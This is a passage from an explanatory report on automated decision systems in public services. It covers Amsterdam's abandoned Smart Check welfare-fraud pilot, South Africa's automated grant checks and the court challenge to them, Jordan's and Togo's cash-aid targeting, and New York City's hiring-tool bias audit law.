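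The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved of the project, but the Participation Council did not. This 15-person advisory committee was made up of benefit recipients, their advocates and other representatives. City staff presented the plan to the committee in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more.

In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, even a fairly good model mostly flags honest people. Suppose it catches 24 of the 30 fraudulent applications in every 1,000 and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 970. It would flag 121 applications, 97 of them not fraudulent. This example slightly understates Smart Check's accuracy,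 because the tool was also meant to find honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. But applicants who make such mistakes may only need help with the form.

The city accepted some of the council's advice on the design, reducing the number of variables and dropping those that could introduce bias, such as age, but it did not accept the advice to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said that the council would never have supported the idea because it feared another scandal and there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system, but this doesn't answer the point about proportionality.

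Elected politicians had little say either. City council members first heard about the project in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Later that year, Amsterdam's audit office criticised how the city made such decisions. According to *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, the office found that whether to use certain algorithms at all is a political choice, but that the city's executive was not making it.

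In *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), its reply to the audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's executive defended the use of algorithms. It argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than staff, and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms. It considered a ban undesirable, but agreed that high-risk algorithms should require its approval.

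### The pilot and the decision to stop

During the pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city's entry in the national list of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. An enforcement officer first checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, a second officer investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

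The model flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were also at greater risk of being wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for.

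So the pilot's bias resembled that of the caseworkers. It isn't possible to tell which was worse, because the model had fully replaced caseworkers' selection and there was nothing to compare it with over the same period. (Pulitzer Center's account differs on this point, and describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.)

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the executive member responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

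### Why it failed, and whether it was worth trying

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. This made its scores far too high for ordinary applicants. A score of 0.56, for example, means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If half the training cases but only 7 per cent of real applications deserve investigation, and the two groups are otherwise alike, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07/0.93. The result is odds of about 0.096, or a 9 per cent chance that the application deserves investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

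The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications are not many once divided into groups. If half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a gap of 22 per cent between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, such a gap would arise about one time in thirty. Lighthouse Reports examined eight groupings, which makes one such gap less surprising. Reweighting may also have overcorrected for nationality, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the training files. A longer test could have distinguished between these explanations, but it would have subjected more people to needless investigations.

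The project's supporters think it shows that careful testing works. Amsterdam stopped within months, while Rotterdam used its score for about four years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, considers returning to caseworkers itself a decision, since the city knew that they were biased too. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

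De Zwart and the Participation Council objected to the aim itself. De Zwart considers it illegitimate to use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do next. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so. She wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that recipients face. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, support part of this argument with evidence from Rotterdam. Rotterdam's model gave considerable weight to a woman's age when she first had a child and to her number of children, but lacked obvious information such as how much benefit she had received. They trace this suspicion of migrant mothers to Dutch welfare policy from long before the algorithm.

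The pilot's results are enough to justify stopping it, even though they don't settle that dispute. The tool led to more investigations and was no better at finding problems, so it failed at its purpose regardless of its bias. The city still has to choose which applications to check, so the question of what to aim for remains open. Checking a random sample would give every applicant the same chance of being investigated, but would find fewer mistakes.

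### What openness achieved

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) points out that few outsiders have tested a public body's tool on its real decisions. Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in January 2023 and received them at once. It had needed nearly two years to get the material from Rotterdam, which released the training data only by accident, hidden in the code of a web page.

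European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement that the journalists know of. The tests revealed the disadvantage for parents and showed how reweighting had changed the results. The journalists had to trust the city, which could in principle have sent false numbers. They saw no sign of that, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

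Openness helped the applicants less. The Participation Council learned enough to object but had no power to stop the pilot, and the tests by Lighthouse Reports came too late to protect anyone in it. The public register entry is also misleading. It was last changed in September 2025 and lists the tool as out of use, but it still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects cases better than staff. It contains no results from the pilot.

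### What Dutch authorities have done since

Bodaar says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city has also replaced the Participation Council, which the city council abolished in January 2024. The decision cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Former members cannot join the new advisory council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) reserves at least six of up to twelve seats for welfare clients or their organisations. The city's guidance on public participation, *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (openresearch.amsterdam), now presents Smart Check as an example in which the old council gave "valuable input", but omits that the council had asked the city to stop.

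In Rotterdam, a board of academic experts, the Algoritmeadviesraad, began advising on algorithms in August 2022. When the privacy regulator expressed concern that the city was building a new version of its fraud model, Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) denied doing so. The city's audit office has since published a second report on the city's algorithms, which was much milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. But the office counted at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms, while Bagchi found only 18 from Rotterdam in the national register.

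The national student-finance agency has also come under scrutiny. In 2023 lawyers reported that 97 per cent of 397 clients whom the agency had accused of fraud had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer may not be typical of everyone accused. The agency stopped using its risk score that year. In 2024 parliament received an internal investigation and a follow-up study by the national statistics office and the organisation Algorithm Audit, both listed in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

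Bagchi found that the ten largest municipalities often had no legal basis for their algorithms and that their impact assessments were sometimes missing or too limited. Breda had searched data for signs of fraud and then carried out intrusive home visits in poor neighbourhoods, even though it knew it had no legal basis.

De Zwart has suggested that a city should instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Amsterdam has taken a small step in that direction. Since July 2025 it has used a tool, described in Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, that identifies qualifying requests for local tax relief and leaves the final decision to staff. It can speed up help for people on low incomes, but only if they have already applied.

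## Cash aid: automated eligibility in South Africa, Jordan and Togo

Amsterdam's Smart Check could trigger an investigation, but staff still decided whether an applicant got welfare. In South Africa, automated checks can refuse someone the Social Relief of Distress grant without a person looking at the case. Jordan ranks poor families with a formula, and Togo used satellite images and phone records to choose whom to pay during the pandemic. None of these three programmes had enough money for everyone in poverty.

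### From the online form to the appeal

South Africa introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It paid R350 a month at first and has paid R370, about US$23, since April 2024. Applicants may have no more than R624 a month of their own. A High Court judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) handles an application.

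The applicant first fills in an online form. This has been the only way to apply since April 2022, although people who want other social grants can get help at a SASSA office. The online-only rule shuts out people who have no smartphone, no signal or little experience with computers. The government's lawyers suggested that these people could borrow a phone from a friend, a relative or their chief.

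SASSA then looks for the applicant in the records of the home affairs department, the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. A match may mean that the applicant has an income, but these records are often out of date. Someone who lost a job or left college a year ago can still be listed as a worker or student, and SASSA does not check why they are listed.

The bank check then adds up the month's deposits. If they exceed R624, SASSA refuses the grant, whatever the money was for. Suppose Thandi has no wage, but her brother sends her R400 for a funeral and a neighbour without a bank account has R300 paid into Thandi's. She fails because her deposits total R700. The organisations that brought the case also alleged that the check counts money twice when it moves within a household. If R650 is paid into one partner's account and then transferred to the other's,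 both could fail, although they have only R325 each. The bank check overrides government records when the two conflict.

SASSA repeats the check every month, so a single gift can interrupt a grant that someone already receives.

A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal. The rules that the court examined barred new evidence, so Thandi could not have sent a note from her neighbour. A lawyer for the organisations later said that people lodge a million appeals a month and that the tribunal refuses 99 per cent of them, which he called a "massive red flag" (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The refusal rate certainly suggests that appeals rarely help, but it can't show how many of the first decisions were wrong, because a tribunal that consults the same data will refuse nearly everyone whether or not those decisions were right.

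The government replied that applicants are told why they failed and can correct the record in the relevant database. That could work for an old employment record, if the agency that holds it acts quickly. It would not help Thandi, because her bank's record is accurate and the mistake is treating the deposits as income.

### The numbers before the court

The first three columns below come from the judgment, and the others follow from them.

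| Month | Applications | Approvals | Not approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 4.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 5.7 million | 59% |

New regulations took effect in April 2022, and approvals fell by almost half. The approval rate did not change, so the immediate cause was that far fewer people applied. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the updated digital process, but the online-only rule can't be the whole explanation, because it was still in force a year later, when applications had recovered to 14 million. The April regulations had also cut the income limit to R350, and the government raised it to R624 that August after an organisation called the Black Sash went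 to court.

The lower approval rate in 2023 is more troubling because the income limit was by then much higher than in April 2022, though some of the 5.7 million people without approval did have other income. A 2021 report by the university research unit SALDRU and a National Treasury team gives the best-known estimate of wrongful refusals. It suggested that the system was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35 per cent. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs; they didn't recheck individual refusals. The organisations cited the estimate in court, but the judge did not adopt it as a finding.

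He relied instead on a simpler comparison between the 10.5 million people the government budgeted for and the more than 18.3 million who, it accepted, had too little to support themselves. Both sides agreed that 10 to 15 per cent of successful applicants went unpaid each month, which would be roughly 0.8 to 1.2 million people at the March 2023 level.

### Why the High Court ruled against the system

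The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants brought the case in 2023. South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must extend step by step within its available resources. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled that several of the grant's regulations breached that right.

He agreed with the government that public money needs protection against fraud, but held that safeguards must be reasonable and that these were not. The grant has the same legal status as other social grants, so he saw no justification for denying its applicants help in person. Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable, and he called it "absurd" to make poor people responsible for keeping the state's records up to date. The bank check took no account of what a deposit was for, and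 SASSA had described it in its own reports as a blunt instrument.

Twala also concluded that the barriers served to cut the number of recipients and save money. The government denied this and said it only wanted to exclude people who didn't qualify. Thandi would lose her grant whatever the government's motive, though the motive matters to the legal argument.

Twala's order allows applications at SASSA offices and new evidence on appeal. It defines income as regular money from work, business or investments. Other support counts only if it is regular and the recipient has a legal right to it, so a gift from a brother would not count. The order also declares the database and bank checks invalid and requires plans to fix late payments and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. Twala did not set the new amounts because he considered that a matter for the government. He also rejected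 a complaint about asking applicants how they support themselves, which he considered acceptable provided SASSA disregards money that isn't income.

### Fraud, cost and the appeal

Twala himself granted leave to appeal in March 2025 because of the case's complexity and seriousness (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

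The government's lawyers argued that only an online system could cope with about 15 million people, and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that one of the judges asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at a SASSA office. The government pointed to self-help kiosks, but the other side's lawyer said that only some offices had them. *IEJ And #PayTheGrants Challenge Government Over Barriers Blocking Access To SRD Grant* (BizCommunity, 2026) reports that, in earlier court papers, the department had cited complaints on X as proof that applicants could get online. But people who cannot get online are the least likely to complain on X.

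The argument about scale is weak against the order on applications, which keeps the online form and adds offices as an alternative. It is stronger against the order on checks, because without the databases and the bank check, the regulations leave SASSA with only the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. The Treasury says that SASSA would then pay people who don't need the grant. The organisations had offered the court a narrower option that would have required SASSA to correct the bank check's faults and ignore its results until then. SASSA could also ask an applicant about a large deposit instead of automatically refusing the grant. This would take staff time, but less than examining every application by hand.

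The Treasury's lawyer told the court that the changes would require between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, according to Damons, though Roberts gives the upper figure as R109 billion. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people who already qualify would cost about R81 billion a year, some R44 billion more than paying the current 8.5 million. Much of the rest of the Treasury's estimate must come from a higher grant and a higher income limit. A government could therefore pay everyone who already qualifies without spending the full amount, although the extra R44 billion would more than double the cost of the grant.

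The Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court, argued that a person whom an automated system refuses survival support should also receive "individualised, intelligible reasons", not just an online rejection.

The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people were receiving the grant. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 but put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until the judgment, because a loss could force it to rewrite the policy. The disputed checks may also be spreading. In its June statement *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the think tank IEJ accused the Treasury of using budget conditions to make SASSA apply similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people.

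### Jordan's ranking by 57 indicators

Jordan's main cash programme, Takaful, began in 2019 with World Bank support. In 2022 it paid 120,000 households between 40 and 136 dinars a month (US$56 to $192). Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) explains how the government's National Aid Fund selects households. Applicants report their income and expenses online, and the fund adds data from 37 government agencies. It first removes households that don't meet basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian head and living below the poverty line. A formula then uses 57 indicators to estimate the income and wealth of the rest, and the fund pays the poorest until the budget runs out.

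The indicators include water and electricity use, cars, livestock and small businesses, which are unreliable proxies for wealth in some households. A woman in one of Jordan's poorest villages told Human Rights Watch that her family used its car to carry water and sometimes could not afford the diesel. The programme paid the family in 2021 but dropped them in 2022, and she believed the car was the reason.

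The fund replied that no single indicator excludes a household, and that owning an old car only makes payment less likely. But it acknowledged that it automatically excludes households that own a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars.

The fund also uses an applicant's declared income only if it is higher than the formula's estimate; otherwise it uses the estimate. A family whose income the formula overestimates therefore can't correct the error by reporting its income accurately.

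Some applicants said they could submit the form only if their expenses matched their income, while the fund said expenses could exceed income by about 20 per cent. Either limit would hide the debts of someone like Abdelhameed, a coffee-shop worker in Amman who earned 250 dinars a month and spent 460, including 140 on rent. Even the looser limit would have let him report only about 300 dinars of expenses.

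The clearest structural bias Human Rights Watch found is that the formula counts only Jordanian citizens when it measures household size. Jordanian women cannot pass on citizenship to their husbands and children as men can, so the household of a woman with a foreign husband and three children without citizenship counts as one person instead of five. Her family may receive less money or none.

These findings rest on 70 interviews, 36 of them with people who had applied to Takaful, as well as World Bank documents and Facebook posts. They show how the rules can harm particular families, but not how many eligible households the formula misses. The World Bank responded that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan. That claim compares Takaful with other programmes, so it could be true even if Takaful leaves out many poor families.

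The fund would not release the full list of indicators or their weights, which it described as internal and "constantly changing". So a family that loses its payments can't tell whether the cause was a change in its circumstances or in the formula. Human Rights Watch asked the government to publish the weights and the exclusion errors, and to move towards benefits for everyone in certain groups, such as children and older people. It cited an estimate that a modest package of these benefits would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1 per cent of the country's GDP. Universal payments would not require estimating anyone's poverty, but they would also go to families who could manage without them.

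The programme seems to have kept its basic design at least until February 2024, when CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University, described it as an automated scheme with the same range of payments. CHRGJ also listed similar schemes in countries including Morocco, Iraq and Mauritania.

### How Togo searched for the poorest

Togo had no register of household incomes when it launched its emergency programme, Novissi, in April 2020. It first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the voter roll. When the programme expanded to rural areas, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to find the poorest people in the poorest places. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they helped to build and then evaluated.

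The team began with wealth estimates that other researchers had derived from satellite images for each 2.4-kilometre square of land. They averaged these by canton, the smallest administrative unit, to identify the 100 poorest cantons. They then surveyed thousands of phone users about their living conditions and matched the answers to their phone records. A model trained on this data learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty and estimated every subscriber's daily consumption.

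The phone records contain no conversations but are still revealing. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) reports that operators' records of mobile money transactions include both parties' phone numbers, the amount and each party's balance.

People registered through a short text-based survey on their phones, and those who qualified received five monthly payments by mobile money. This phase ran from November 2020 to August 2021, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

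The budget covered 29 per cent of people in the chosen cantons, so Aiken and colleagues used a survey of 8,915 phone users to test how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would miss. The table includes the AUC, the measure from the Los Angeles housing study. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Poorest people missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with a trained model | 53% | 0.70 |
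| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 0.61 |
| Poorest prefectures first | 61% | 0.64 |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 0.59 |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 0.57 |
| Random choice | 70% | 0.50 |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 0.45 |

If 290 payments were available for 1,000 phone users, the model would reach about 136 of the 290 poorest. Choosing by canton would reach 96, and choosing at random would reach 87. The model's other 154 payments would go to people outside the poorest 29 per cent, many of whom would still be poor, because more than half of Togo's population lives below the poverty line.

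The model was clearly better than the government's other options during the pandemic, but it still missed more than half of its target group. The original rule did worse than chance in these areas, which is understandable because it was meant to help city workers during a lockdown.

The size of the advantage depends on the setting. Compared with choosing by area, exclusion errors fell by about 13 and 21 per cent in the rural programme and by 4 per cent in a simulated nationwide programme. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, mistakenly attributes the whole range of 4 to 21 per cent to the rural programme. In the nationwide simulation, the phone model missed 50 per cent of the poorest, while a rule that gave all the money to agricultural workers missed 48 per cent. That rule is easy to understand, so a simpler method need not be less accurate. The spending rule in the table is almost as easy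 to explain but barely improved on chance.

Aiken and colleagues could not measure consumption by phone, so in the rural test they estimated each person's poverty from other survey answers. Those estimates capture only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. The rural results therefore show how well the model reproduced another imperfect measure of poverty.

### Who the Togo figures leave out

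People without access to a phone could not receive Novissi payments. The rural survey covered only phone users, so the 53 per cent error doesn't include them. If one in ten of the poorest people had no phone, the model would reach 47 per cent of the other nine-tenths, or 42 per cent of the whole group, and the real exclusion error would be 58 per cent. The comparison between methods would change less, because any method that pays through mobile money would miss the same people. Sharing a phone might let someone register, but her score would then depend partly on other people's calls.

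The model's accuracy also varied by region. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes this as unsurprising, since wealth, phone ownership and phone habits differ across the country. An average error for the whole programme can therefore hide a region where the model works badly, and people there would have no way of noticing.

Phone habits also change over time. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10 to 14 per cent. That loss is nearly as large as the model's gain over choosing recipients by area. A government that built such a model in an emergency and left it running could soon lose most of the benefit.

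Phone records work best as a supplement where better data exist. In the nationwide simulation, Togo could have missed as few as 37 per cent of the poorest with a complete and current register of households, compared with 50 per cent with the phone model, though a real register would go out of date too. *Poverty Mapping* also describes a test in Afghanistan, where a phone model identified the poorest households with an AUC of 0.68. A list of household assets did slightly better, at 0.73, and combining phone data with survey measures raised the AUC to 0.78.

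### What a refused applicant could check

In South Africa the income limit and the types of check are public. Thandi could identify the two deposits that disqualified her from the grant, but she has no one with the authority to accept her explanation. The public rules helped the organisations that went to court, because they could show the judge exactly which words in the regulations excluded people.

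A rejected family in Jordan would need both the weights and its own data to find an error. Publishing the weights could tempt some people to hide an asset, but the car and business limits are already known and create the same temptation. Publication would help applicants much less in Togo, where eligibility depended on a complex combination of phone habits. A farmer who learned that the timing of her calls had lowered her score could not easily judge whether that was fair.

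She considered the survey a better safeguard than an explanation because it measured how often the model was wrong. South Africa could run a similar survey. Interviewing about 1,000 randomly chosen people whom SASSA had refused would show the share of wrongful refusals to within about 3 percentage points, at very little cost compared with a grant worth more than R30 billion a year. The interviewers would also have to visit households that never applied, since people who could not open the online form do not appear among the refusals.

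## Mandatory bias audits: New York City's hiring law

The error rates of Togo's phone model are public because the researchers who helped build it chose to measure and publish them. Employers have little reason to publish such figures about their hiring software voluntarily. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, requires them to publish some. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithms.

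### Which tools and employers the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. It does not exempt nonprofits. The law applies if the job is based at an office in the city at least part of the time, if the job is fully remote but attached to an office in the city, or if the employment agency is located in the city.

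The tool must produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation, and a computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights. The law therefore does not cover a points score with weights that staff set by hand, or software that only transcribes interviews. A language model that rates applications from one to ten probably meets this part of the definition.

The city's rules exclude many uses by covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A charity that gives the software's score 40 per cent of the total mark, and an essay and references 30 per cent each, needs an audit. It wouldn't need one if the score and the essay counted for 40 per cent each. But the tool's real influence may differ greatly from its official weight, because people often follow AI advice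 that they are free to ignore, as the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues showed.

Outreach is also exempt. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that employers do not need an audit to use software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. Software that never suggests the vacancy to certain groups could therefore skew the pool of applicants before the law applies.

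### Calculating the ratio by hand

An independent auditor must test the tool within the year before its use. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. The city doesn't approve or license auditors. The auditor must at least compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and groups defined by both sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women and White men. Comparing these narrower groups can reveal unequal treatment that broader comparisons can miss. An adviser had raised this problem in Amsterdam. The law doesn't require a comparison by age or disability.

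In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

White selection rate = 412 / 797 = 51.7%

Black selection rate = 170 / 390 = 43.6%

Impact ratio = 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84.

The White rate is the highest of any racial group in the example, so every group's rate is divided by it. The result is above 0.8, the federal rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

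If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, then compares the share of each group that scored above it. This comparison can give a different result from the one that matters to applicants. In the following invented example, a charity's software scores 100 applicants from each of two groups on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Pass mark | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
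|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | Fails |
| 4 or more | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | Passes |
| 3 or more | 90 | 88 | 0.98 | Passes |

The median score is 3, so the auditor counts everyone with a 4 or 5 and publishes a ratio of 0.90. If the charity interviews only people with a 5, the ratio for its actual decision is 0.60. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) used theoretical examples in *Local Law 144* to show that the median measure can underestimate bias because it does not capture how scores differ elsewhere in the range. The problem also occurs with real applications, such as those for the Texas teaching jobs, where the group that did best changed with the cut-off.

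A ratio of 0.60 doesn't prove that the tool is biased either. If both groups had the same chance of getting a 5, a gap of at least eight people would still arise about one time in seven. And a real gap could reflect differences in qualifications, which the calculation leaves out.

Auditors may combine data from several employers. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The other employers don't need to have hired for similar jobs. Combining data can hide a problem at a small organisation. Suppose the pool has 5,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the tool selected 50 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other, a ratio of 0.96. A charity then adds 100 applicants from each group, of whom the tool selected 50 and 30. The charity's own ratio is 0.60, but the pool's ratio only falls to 0.95.

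The rules also leave much to the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a broader audit, which also examines how the organisation governs the tool and assesses its risks. An auditor doing this broader audit could ask why a charity had set its pass mark at 5, which the law doesn't require anyone to ask.

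### What applicants learn, and what happens after a bad result

Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection or scoring rate and impact ratio. At least ten business days in advance, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's jobs page is enough, so someone who applies through another website could easily miss it.

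The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", but under the city's rules the employer doesn't have to provide an alternative. The law also doesn't entitle an applicant to see her own score. She may learn that the tool selects Black women at 0.85 times the rate of White men, but not whether it rejected her or why.

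An employer can keep using a tool even if the audit finds a large disparity. The department's guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, and an applicant could use the published figures in a complaint under them. The audit therefore works mainly by giving other people evidence, which also gives an employer with a poor ratio a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

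The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. Thirty days of use could lead to fines of up to $44,000 ($500 + 29 × $1,500), plus penalties for missing notices. Fines of this size are modest for a large employer such as a bank but would be a much heavier burden for a small charity.

### Few published audits and few complaints

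Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues, which found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months. That is a small number for a city the size of New York, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use an automated hiring tool, or might use one but give its score no more weight than an interview. It may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and stopped using the tool. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to publish their reasons, so outsiders can't tell a lawful exemption from a violation.

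The published audits are also a poor guide to hiring software in general. If employers with bad results are less likely to publish them, the published ratios will look better than those across all the tools in use.

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because the department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer failed to notify her.

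Even people who knew what to report had trouble doing so. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. His staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

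The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. All 32 companies had published something, so the reviews provide no information about employers that published nothing.

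The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, check that employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Enforcement therefore still relies on complaints, which is its main weakness, because the people best able to complain are those whom employers have already notified.

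### A tougher regulator in 2026

The city has since given the department more staff and money. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a new research and analytics division that can support complex investigations, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, workers' rights, prices and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring software.

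In October 2026, the city council heard from technology companies, whistleblowers and workers' advocates at its first citywide hearing on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine had set out a strategy based on enforcing existing laws. For Local Law 144, this would mean asking employers without a published audit what software they use and how much weight they give it. The Comptroller noted that the law already allows such proactive checks.

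City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city to study how algorithmic tools affect its own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't require the study to include impact ratios.

### Employers' objections

When the council passed Local Law 144, Littler, a law firm that represents employers, warned that the law would make a wide range of hiring tools "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. An annual audit costs a charity that hires ten people a year far more per hire than it costs a bank. Sharing a vendor's audit reduces the cost but, as the pooled example shows, can make the result nearly meaningless for a small employer.

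Impact ratios are also less reliable for small groups. In one of the city's examples, two of four Pacific Islander women score above the median, giving them an impact ratio of 0.67. If one more had done so, the ratio would have been 1.00. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but these four are 2.4 per cent of the 168 applicants. Ratios from such small samples call for caution, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. Auditors can explain this uncertainty in the summary, and a charity could get more reliable figures by combining several years of its own data, without mixing in other employers' jobs.

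Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex, and the city doesn't let auditors infer it from names or other data. The example with 797 White applicants leaves out 250 people for this reason. If 50 of them were Black and the tool had selected 10 of those 50, the Black selection rate would be 180 out of 440, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.79. The auditor must publish the number of people left out, so readers can at least see when the missing data could change the conclusion. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list data reliability and demographic coverage among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, although their company makes software for complying with the law.

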